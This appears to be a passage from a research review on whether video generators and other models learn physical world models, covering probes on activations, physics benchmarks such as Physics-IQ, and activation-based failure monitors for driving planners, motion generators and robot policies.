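*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) contains the result closest to prediction. Its agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions, and the bets do not affect the environment. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, both with high confidence. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet badly after at least one. To perform well on average, an agent therefore needs a memory that distinguishes such histories.

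The theorem still does not require a transformer to have a compact state, because any memory satisfies it, including a complete copy of the past. Nayebi notes that the memory also needs to preserve only the distinctions that affect the bets. In Othello with the trapping rule and no flips, for example, no bet about a real game depends on a disc's colour separately from its square. Accurate prediction guarantees even less about whether a model has learned physical laws, as the orbit transformer's failure to recover Newton's law illustrates.

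For passive predictors, the case for world models therefore rests mainly on experiments. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports one that tests a precise theoretical prediction. Researchers trained transformers on sequences of symbols produced by a process with hidden states. The best predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates these probabilities after every symbol. For one process, the possible sets of probabilities form a fractal when plotted. A linear map from the trained network's final activations closely reproduced this fractal, although the network was trained only on the symbols.

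## What these results say about future capabilities

If a probe can read a falling ball's position from a video generator, a forecaster still needs separate evidence for each future capability they might expect. Whether the next version will draw falls correctly depends on the layers that turn the position into a picture. For a little extra training to turn the generator into a good ball tracker, it is only necessary that the training can access the position information. A robot using the generator to catch a ball must also predict what its own movements will do and choose one before the ball lands.

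### Physics-IQ scores since January 2025

Physics-IQ, introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), tests whether a video generator can continue a film of a real experiment, such as a row of dominoes falling. Researchers filmed each of 66 experiments twice from three angles. The generator receives a written description and either the last frame before the event or the three seconds leading up to it, then produces the next five seconds. The score reflects how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how strongly the picture changes, and in its individual pixels. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the first take as well as the second take does.

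Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found that about a third of the prompts were unclear or wrong and that many recordings contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected both and scored each video separately:

score = ¼ × [min(1, r_E/v_E) + the sum of min(1, v_M/r_M) over three measures of overlap].

Here v is the result for the generated video and r is the result for the second take. E is the pixel error, and M is the overlap between the changing areas of two videos. If the overlap is 0.3 for the generated video and 0.6 for the second take, the generator gets half the credit for that measure.

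The table gives scores by date of publication. The scores on the original test come from *MAGI-1* (2025), *Cosmos 3* (2026) and the paper that introduced the test. Those on the corrected test come from *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) and *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which presents LingBot-Video.

| Published | Generator | Input | Original test | Corrected test |
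|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sora | One frame | 10.0 | – |
| January 2025 | Runway Gen 3 | One frame | 22.8 | – |
| January 2025 | VideoPoet | Several frames | 29.5 | – |
| May 2025 | MAGI-1 | One frame | 30.2 | – |
| May 2025 | MAGI-1 | Video | 56.0 | – |
| June 2026 | Wan 2.2 | One frame | 38.3 | – |
| June 2026 | Wan 2.2, best of several videos | One frame | 44.4 | – |
| July 2026 | LingBot-Video | One frame | – | 40.4 |
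| September 2026 | MiniMax H3 Max | One frame | – | 36.2 |
| September 2026 | Cosmos3-Super | One frame | – | 42.7 |
| September 2026 | StrucPhysVideo | One frame | – | 45.5 |

Scores have risen steadily, but even the best generators working from one frame score less than half of what a repeat of the experiment would. Some of the shortfall is due to missing information, since one frame of a rolling ball doesn't show its speed. MAGI-1 did much better when its input also showed the motion.

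The two tests use different scales and rank generators differently. When Rädsch and colleagues compared six generators under both, 11 of the 15 pairs kept their order. Small leads are also unreliable. LingBot-Video scored 40.4 when its makers tested it but 37.9 when the StrucPhysVideo team repeated the test. That 2.5-point difference is almost as large as StrucPhysVideo's lead over Cosmos3-Super.

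StrucPhysVideo is LingBot-Video trained further on 20,000 hours of video, half of it chosen for physical events. Training with ordinary captions raised the score from 37.9 to 43.9, and training with captions focused on physics raised it to 45.5. Most of the gain therefore came from the further training itself, which may have taught the generator something new or helped it make better use of what it already represented.

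WMReward, a method described in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), raised Wan 2.2's score from 38.3 to 44.4 without any training. It uses V-JEPA 2 to score several videos for physical plausibility and keeps the best. Wan could evidently produce better videos than it usually did. But V-JEPA 2 scored the videos, so the result doesn't show that Wan's own activations could have been used to pick the best one. *Proprio* (2026) gives more direct evidence on this point. It uses signals from a generator's own denoising to improve the physics of its videos, and in several settings this works better than relying on a separate network.

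### Impossible videos, falling objects and dice

In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (October 2025) tested twelve video generators on pairs of rendered videos, one physically possible and one impossible, rather than on videos the generators made. They added the same noise to both videos in a pair and measured how well each generator predicted it. A generator made an error if its prediction was no better for the possible video, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The generators' average error rates ranged from 43.6% to 60.8%.

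Larger generators usually had lower error rates. Wan 2.1 had an error rate of 48.0% with 1.3 billion weights and 43.8% with 14 billion. CogVideoX was an exception, with 48.2% at 2 billion weights and 49.8% at 5 billion. Many of the larger models are also newer and have different designs, so size may not explain the whole trend.

Error rates also varied widely between types of scene. The larger Wan was wrong on 13% of pendulum pairs but 64% of river pairs, and several generators were wrong on more than 80% of pairs showing waving cloth. Random guessing would be wrong on about 50%, so in the worst cases the generators tended to favour the impossible video. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some impossible motions are easier to predict, a problem that also affects surprise in V-JEPA 2. Their ranking of generators still agreed moderately with people's ratings of generated videos (Kendall's τ =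 0.44), with about 72% of pairs of generators in the same order.

*RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, August 2026) tested the finished videos of eight generators. It gave each generator the first frame of each of 100 simulated scenes in which objects fall, bounce or collide. It then compared each object's path in three dimensions with the simulator's and divided the error by the distance the objects should have moved. Seedance 2.0 Fast had the lowest error, 1.98, and Cosmos Predict 2.5 the highest, 2.84. Generators whose frames looked more like the simulator's tended to have larger path errors, with a correlation of 0.89 across the eight.

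Errors in the estimated depth probably account for much of the size of these errors. In a scene with one falling object, the generators scored 3.8 to 5.7, while an object that hung in the air would score about 1 if measured perfectly. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026) supports the broader finding with 40 measured tasks. The eight generators it tested also did better at keeping videos smooth than at passing physical tests.

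*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) tested whether video generators give chance events the right probabilities. Six generators each produced 32 videos per scene for nine scenes, including a die roll and a ball that can go left or right at a fork. Veo 3.1 showed the same face of the die every time. A fair die lands on that face with probability 1/6, so 5/6 of Veo's probability should have gone to the other five faces.

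A generator with the right probabilities and usable videos would score 0 overall. Scores ranged from 0.39 for Seedance 2.0 to 0.65 for Veo 3.1. In 28 of the 44 cases with enough usable videos, the outcomes differed from the right probabilities by more than chance could plausibly explain. Guidance is a setting that makes videos follow the prompt more closely. In the one generator that exposes it, weakening guidance spread the outcomes more widely but produced more unusable videos. Some of the error may therefore come from how people sample from a generator rather than from what it has learned.

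### New tasks with little or no training

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer and colleagues tested Google's Veo 3 on tasks it had not been trained for, such as outlining objects and solving mazes. They gave it a picture and a written instruction, and treated the resulting video as the answer. Veo 3 came out about half a year after Veo 2, and comparing the two shows how quickly such abilities can improve.

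It is less clear which part of the system has the ability. A language model rewrites the prompts before they reach Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solves some of the tasks itself, so they treat the two as one system. This is reasonable for forecasting what users will be able to do, but it makes the results weak evidence about Veo's internal representations. The locked-chest test of MiniMax-H3 also showed how much a prompt can contribute.

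Experiments with light training give mixed evidence on whether a generator needs little training to produce something it already represents. Small readers and adapters can recover depth and surfaces from generators, which gives the idea some support. Training adapters on simulated pendulums also let video generators produce a normal swing, which none of them could do before. A forecast based only on their earlier videos would have missed how little training this took, but nobody probed the generators' activations beforehand to see whether they gave a better indication.

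The orbit transformer is the clearest counterexample. After full fine-tuning, it predicted gravitational force far worse than a linear probe on the frozen network did, which shows that information a probe can read easily can still be lost during adaptation.

Adaptation can also stop helping after a while. Jain and Wu trained a small adapter for Wan 2.2 on 5,000 simulated clips. The path error fell from 2.64 to 2.31 after 1,000 training steps, then rose to 2.59 by step 3,000. The same generator could therefore look easy or hard to adapt, depending on when the researchers stopped training.

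### From predicting video to controlling a robot

In 2025, V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, helped to control a robot. Its developers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how an arm's movements would change the encoder's activations. To choose a movement, the system predicts the activations that each of many short sequences of movements would produce, then picks the sequence that comes closest to the activations for a photograph of the goal. Arms in new settings picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80% of attempts.

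This is good evidence that representations learned from video can make robot control easier to learn. But people supplied photographs of the intermediate steps, so the system did not have to plan the whole task. The result also doesn't show which decodable quantities mattered. Controlling the arm might require the position of a cup but not the information that separates possible from impossible videos.

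Predicting what a robot's camera will see is a more limited ability. StrucPhysVideo trained a version of its generator on AgiBot World-Beta, a collection of robot recordings, and over 500 hours of general video to predict the video that results from a robot's commands. In September 2026, it compared this version with an existing system, DreamDojo, on 5,000 clips from a related collection. The gripper's predicted path scored 0.833 for accuracy, against 0.791 for DreamDojo, and a vision-language model rated the interactions with objects 3.47 out of 5, against 3.37. The paper does not use these predictions to control a robot and leaves planning and control to future work.

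A robot would also need to know how likely each outcome is. If a movement has a one-in-six chance of knocking over a glass, the glass should fall in about five of every 32 futures a planner samples. A generator that always shows the most likely outcome, as Veo 3.1 did with the die, would make the movement look safe.

A system can do things that its generator could not do alone. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that, like Matrix-Game 4.0, leave some of the work to a separate program. For such a system, failure to find a quantity in the generator's activations is weak evidence that the system will lack the related ability.

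### Do outputs understate what a generator has learned?

The best evidence that a model's ordinary outputs understate its abilities comes from improvements made without changing its weights. Choosing among several videos raised Wan 2.2's score by 6.1 points. Clearer prompts substantially improved Sora 2's score, mainly by reducing unwanted camera movement. In chess, adding a skill direction made a network play much better after a random opening.

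Only the chess result depended on a representation that a probe had found in the network. The gains from selection and prompting show that a generator's output varies, and researchers can discover that variation without probes.

What a probe can decode from a model can also overstate what the model has learned to do. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that probes at the best layers of three generators separated possible from impossible videos with over 76% accuracy at almost every noise level. One of the generators was the smaller CogVideoX, but in LikePhys that model's own denoising favoured the possible video in only about 52% of pairs. The two tests used different videos, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it fits the results for VideoMAE-v2, where a probe could detect impossible events that the network's prediction errors barely reflected.

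The two tests also rank generators differently. The probes were most accurate on the small Wan 2.1, at 88.9% in its best layer, and accuracy fell as the networks' layers became wider. Esmati and colleagues suggest that wider networks also store fine visual detail, which dilutes the physical signal. In LikePhys, LTX-Video had a lower error rate than the small Wan, 44.7% against 48.0%. Three generators are too few to establish a pattern, but a higher probe score doesn't guarantee a better score on other physics tests.

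*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* gives another reason for caution. It found that activations in human-motion models revealed almost nothing about balance or flight that the models' own drafts didn't already show. For now, repeated sampling, better prompts and short training runs are more direct ways to find out what a generator could soon do, while probes are more useful for suggesting where to intervene.

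### Testing whether probes can forecast performance

Jain and Wu come closest to comparing probe scores with later performance. They fitted probes for each object's position before and after retraining nearly all of Wan 2.2's diffusion network on their 5,000 clips. The probe scores in the table are averages over 30 layers and five noise levels.

| Network | Linear probe (R²) | Nonlinear probe (R²) | Path error |
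|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.39 | 0.77 | – |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 2.64 |
| Wan 2.2 after training on the clips | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2.11 |

The probe scores and the videos improved together, but that doesn't show that one predicts the other. The clips used to test the probes also came from the retrained network's training set, so its probe scores may be higher than they would be on new scenes. Jain and Wu also used the same 100 scenes to pick the version with the lowest path error and to report that error.

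Position matters to the network, since deleting the directions associated with it raised Wan's denoising error by 0.60, compared with 0.02 for other directions that carried the same amount of variation. Position is therefore a better candidate for forecasting than a quantity the network may ignore. The velocity results are much less informative because the linear probes failed, with an average R² of about −15. Kneifl and colleagues did read speed accurately from a larger Wan model in simpler scenes.

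No researchers appear to have recorded probe scores first and then shown that they predicted later performance. Yuan and colleagues propose their own measure for monitoring training and choosing between versions of a model, but they did not test whether it predicts later performance.

A proper test would start with many generators from separate training runs. Within a single run, almost everything improves with time, so probe scores and video quality would rise together even if they were unrelated. For each generator, researchers would record its current benchmark score, its size and a probe score from a layer chosen in advance. They would then give every generator the same extra training and measure its performance again. The useful quantity is

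gain = R²(current score + size + probe) − R²(current score + size),

where each R² measures how well those inputs predict the later performance of generators left out of the fitting. The probe has forecasting value only if the gain is reliably above zero.

With only eight generators, as in RigidBench, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, about once in twenty tries. A researcher who fitted 150 probes, one for each combination of layer and noise level, and reported only the best would almost certainly find one that strong by chance.

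The same design could test all three forecasts. Researchers could measure how accurate the physics is in the next version's videos, how accurate the model is on a new task after a fixed amount of training, and how often a robot succeeds after a fixed number of hours of robot data. A probe might predict one of these and not the others. For example, a probe for position might predict how well a robot finds a cup, but not whether the generator will show the cup falling correctly.

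## Monitoring driving, robot and motion models from their activations

A probe could help people monitor a model in use, even if they cannot use it to predict what later versions will do. When a language model writes out its reasoning, a person or another program can check that text for problems, although it may leave things out. A network that drives a car or moves a robot arm usually outputs only positions or movements, and a bad movement can do damage in under a second.

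A probe on a model's activations might detect problems earlier than existing checks. Engineers can check a planned movement for collisions and use cameras or force sensors to notice accidents, but a smooth movement may still be wrong for the task, and a camera may reveal a dropped cup only after it has fallen. The probe also adds little computation, because the network has already produced the activations.

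### Speed and direction in traffic forecasts

A self-driving car has to predict how other road users will move. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) studies three transformers that make these predictions: Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. Each receives a map, traffic light states and the recent movements of nearby road users, and predicts six possible paths for each road user.

Linear probes could classify a road user's type, speed, acceleration and direction. On the Waymo dataset, a probe on RedMotion classified speed into one of four classes with 94.5% accuracy. But the network's inputs include past speed and acceleration, so this accuracy is weak evidence that it learned to infer them.

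Taş and Wagner compared activations for slow and fast road users, extracted the main direction of difference, and steered the model by adding it to the activations at various strengths. On the Waymo dataset, the predicted speed changed almost in proportion to the strength (R² = 0.97). In one example, making a car faster also changed its predicted route, which still followed the lanes. On the Argoverse 2 dataset, the probe was only 75.3% accurate, and the predicted speed followed the steering strength much less closely (R² = 0.28).

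The steering directions for speed, acceleration and type of road user were nearly the same, but the one for turning left or right was very different. The direction from slow to fast was only 11° from the direction from pedestrian to vehicle, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90° apart. Taş and Wagner expected some overlap, because vehicles move faster than pedestrians. But a monitor that relied on one of these directions could confuse a running pedestrian with a slow car, even if separate probes can distinguish them.

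Steering could also correct for a change in driving conditions. When the researchers roughly halved the future speeds in the test data, steering towards lower speeds cut the average error of the best forecast by 64%. They knew the size of the change in advance, so the result does not show that a monitor would have detected the change.

Speed and direction also reveal little about what a driver intends. Taş and Wagner did not test for intentions, and there is still no clear evidence that driving models represent them. A good test would take cars with the same recent movements on the same stretch of road and compare those that later turn with those that don't. A probe would have to predict the turns better than the network's own forecasts, which already assign a probability to each path. For now, chess networks' estimates of players' skill are better evidence that a network can represent a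 property of another agent.

### Choosing a path before the planner finishes it

Zhang and colleagues studied three diffusion planners, which choose the car's own path. They had each planner start 16 candidate paths per scene from different random noise, then fitted a linear probe to activations from the first denoising step to predict which finished path would be best. One planner, Alpamayo 1.5, is partly a language model. A network trained on images and text processes the scene, and a second network draws the path. The probe reads only the second network's activations, but that network receives the first network's results.

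For Alpamayo, the table gives the average distance in metres between the chosen path and the one the recorded car took, so lower is better. For ReCogDrive-IL and HDP, it gives a score out of 100 that covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

| How the path was chosen | Alpamayo, one camera | Alpamayo, four cameras | ReCogDrive-IL | HDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.76 | 1.98 | 86.1 | 88.6 |
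| True quality of the first-step preview | 3.41 | 1.45 | 86.2 | 88.8 |
| Probe on first-step activations | 3.09 | 1.72 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| Trained reader of the finished paths | 3.22 | 1.66 | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Best finished path | 1.67 | 0.68 | 90.1 | 90.9 |

The probe achieved between a fifth and a third of the possible improvement over a random choice. It beat the preview in three of the four settings, partly because the candidates' ranking can change during later denoising steps. It also beat the small neural network trained on the finished paths in three settings. But that network received only the coordinates of each path, without the road or the other cars, while the activations include information about the scene. The comparison therefore does not show that the planner's activations contain hidden information about which path is best.

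Early selection saves computation. Alpamayo normally takes ten steps per path, or 160 for all 16 paths. With the probe, it takes one step for each path and nine more for the chosen one, or 25 in total.

Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average activations for each scene before fitting the probe, so its score only compares paths within that scene. The score can be used to choose the best of the 16 paths, but not to warn that all of them are dangerous, for example because they all lead towards a pedestrian.

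The effect on safety in simulated driving was also unclear, because the differences between the probe and random choice were so small that they could easily be due to chance. The researchers ran Alpamayo 300 times for each method and camera setting, with eight candidate paths to choose from at a time. With one camera, the car left the road in 103 runs when the probe chose the path and 110 when the choice was random, and it collided in 41 runs with the probe and 40 with random choice. With four cameras, it left the road in 85 runs with the probe and 90 with random choice, and collided in 14 and 12 respectively.

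### Stopping floating bodies early

For human-motion generators, a preview of the motion can be as useful as a probe. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani tested whether an early warning could save computation by stopping the generation of motions in which the body would float. He counted a motion with any floating as a failure, and 9.4% of motions from the 50-step MDM and 17.7% from the 1,000-step version failed.

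The simplest rule needs no training. It stops generation a fifth of the way through denoising if the clean-sample estimate already shows floating. In the 50-step model, 80% of the motions it flagged ended up floating, and it caught 59% of all floating motions. In the 1,000-step model, the figures were 82% and 47%.

Ghorbani compared early stopping with the simple alternative of finishing every motion, checking it and trying again if it floats. The table shows how much computation each detector saved when both methods delivered the same share of floating motions.

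| Model | Rule on the preview | Probe on a layer | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDM, 50 steps | 3.4–6.7% | 3.6–5.1% | 6.7–14.9% |
| MDM, 1,000 steps | 4.3–9.9% | 4.0–10.7% | 11.9–22.5% |

The probe had no consistent advantage. The preview was also better at ranking motions generated from the same prompt. In the 50-step model, the amount of floating in the preview correlated at 0.57 with the amount in the finished motion, compared with 0.26 for a probe on a layer.

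Ghorbani also derived a formula for the most that any detector could save. Let p be the share of motions that fail for a given prompt, τ the share of a motion's full cost already spent when the detector checks it, and B the maximum number of tries. A perfect detector saves

S = (1 − τ) × Σ(p + p² + … + pᴮ⁻¹) / Σ(1 + p + … + pᴮ⁻¹),

where Σ adds the results for all prompts. With two tries, this becomes

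S = (1 − τ) × p̄/(1 + p̄),

where p̄ is the average failure rate. For the 50-step model, p̄ is 0.094 and τ is 0.22. A thousand requests need 1,000 first attempts and 94 second ones, or 1,094 in total. A perfect detector would stop the 94 failed first attempts after 22% of their cost, which saves as much computation as 0.78 × 94 ≈ 73 full motions. The saving is therefore 73/1,094, or 6.7%.

The limit is low because most motions don't float, so there is little waste to prevent. Floating is also concentrated in certain prompts. For example, when the prompt describes a person walking on a balance beam, the model generates the person but not the beam, so the body floats in nearly every attempt.

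This calculation does not apply to a robot at work, which cannot undo a mistake such as dropping a cup. For such a robot, the value of a warning depends on the damage it prevents.

### Predicting that a robot will fail

*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The paper tests it on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, all built on models trained on images and text. Some of the information the detector uses may therefore come from language training, and a policy without that training might be harder to monitor.

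At each step, SAFE feeds the robot policy's activations from just before the output into a small network, which gives a failure score. The network's training labels show only whether each attempt succeeded. Guessing would score a failed attempt higher than a successful one 50% of the time. In simulation, the better of two versions of SAFE did so 78% of the time on average on new tasks. On a real robot arm, it did so 87% of the time on familiar tasks but only 64% on new ones.

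In two of four simulated settings, SAFE did slightly worse on new tasks than methods that check the policy's output by sampling ten possible movements at every step. Sampling ten movements took 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as sampling one, while SAFE added less than a millisecond. Another method that checks the output measures whether successive planned movements agree. It scored only 38% on new tasks with the real arm.

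With π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE detected 40% of failures after the first step, when the robot had hardly moved. The detector was probably responding to a difficult task or starting position rather than a mistake in progress. Such a warning could still be useful because it would let an operator stop the robot at the start.

Later detectors address a weakness in SAFE's training, which treats every step of a failed attempt as a failure, even if the robot moved correctly until the end. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to give failed attempts a higher peak score than successful ones and, within each failed attempt, to give higher scores after the sharpest rise in score than before it. This improved accuracy, with failures and successes weighted equally, by up to 11.7 percentage points over the best earlier detector of this kind.

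In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a Gemini model to mark when each failure began in videos of failed attempts. They trained their detector, VLA-TUG, only on the steps before that point. The two policies they studied, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, build on models trained on images and text.

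### What a usable monitor must show

Robots often fail in unfamiliar conditions, so a monitor and its alarm threshold must work in scenes unlike those used to fit the monitor. Where failures are rare, the monitor needs a very low false-alarm rate, or most of its alarms will be false. It should also do better than a simpler check on the model's output.

Transfer to new scenes remains limited. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures detected before they happened, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of attempts would score 20%, because it would flag failures and successes at the same rate.

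| Test | VLA-TUG, familiar tasks | VLA-TUG, new tasks | SAFE-LSTM, familiar tasks | SAFE-LSTM, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% | 64.6% | 40.4% |
| Simulation, new skills | 67.8% | 39.0% | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | 44.5% | 25.1% |

VLA-TUG clearly did better than SAFE-LSTM, one of the two versions of SAFE, on new skills in simulation. But on new tasks with a real robot, neither detector did much better than random alarms.

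Training detectors on more varied attempts can help. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated them on attempts with added objects, cluttered backgrounds or reworded instructions. They reported F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On a real robot running π0, their full method raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over nine thresholds. But raising an alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73, because more than half the attempts failed. For π0-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 from always raising an alarm. The averages include strict thresholds that miss many failures, so a well-chosen threshold could do better.

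Most of these detectors use conformal prediction to set their thresholds from the scores of past successful attempts. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), for example, uses 19 successful attempts at each task and sets the threshold at their highest score. If a new successful attempt is made under the same conditions, each of the 20 attempts is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%.

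This 5% is an average over many possible sets of 19 attempts, so the true false-alarm rate for one particular set could be higher. It exceeds 10% only if all 19 scores fall within the lowest 90% of scores for successful attempts, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. The method also doesn't limit how many failures are missed, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out for a similar detector.

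The guarantee can fail when conditions change. In three of five settings, SAFE raised more false alarms on new tasks than its target allowed. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a different operator can also make a threshold inaccurate, so long-term use may require refitting the threshold. Similarly, many probes for speed and other quantities in video generators needed labelled examples to correct their scale in a new scene.

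Podolinsky and colleagues reduced but did not solve this problem. Their method sets targets for both false alarms and early detection, and gives no threshold if the calibration data cannot support them. It withheld a threshold in four to seven of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the targets. When it set one, it always met both targets on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods.

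Rare failures require much lower false-alarm rates than these studies tested. If r is the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures detected and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are correct = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

Suppose a detector catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of successful attempts. If half of all attempts fail, 86% of its alarms are correct (0.30/(0.30 + 0.05)). If one attempt in 1,000 fails, about 0.6% are correct (0.0006/(0.0006 + 0.0999)), so an operator would get roughly 170 alarms for each failure the detector caught.

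For half the alarms to be correct at that failure rate, f would have to be about 0.0006, or one false alarm in about 1,700 successful attempts. Researchers would need about 5,000 successful attempts with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that f was this low. The surgical study tested its detectors on 80 successful attempts, and Podolinsky and colleagues collected only 3,180 attempts in total, including failures. These studies are therefore too small to show that a detector would be usable where failures are this rare.

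It is also unclear how much activations add to what a good check on the output can detect. Park and colleagues found that their detector was 13.1 percentage points more accurate than a vision-language model that monitored the robot, and more than 2,000 times faster. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports that one of its two signals works well when the robot makes rapid, jerky movements and the other when it repeats an action endlessly, but that only the combination was reliable across tasks.

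None of these comparisons measures what the activations add to a detector trained equally well on the camera images and planned movements. A test like Ghorbani's for human-motion generators would compare two detectors on new tasks, one trained on images and movements and the other on the same data plus activations.

A probe might be worth using for its speed even if the activations added no information. VLA-TUG adds 0.12 milliseconds to a GR00T-N1.7 computation that takes 54 milliseconds.

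A monitor also needs a safe response to an alarm. In examples from Podolinsky and colleagues, the system paused the robot and moved its gripper or camera towards the right place, and the robot then completed the task. They did not measure how often such corrections work. A probe that gives good warnings may be a poor tool for correcting the model, since some Othello networks contained a representation of the board that probes could read but researchers could not edit. Stopping the machine or handing control to a person is simpler than correcting the model, but doing so safely is much harder in a moving car than with a robot arm at a table.
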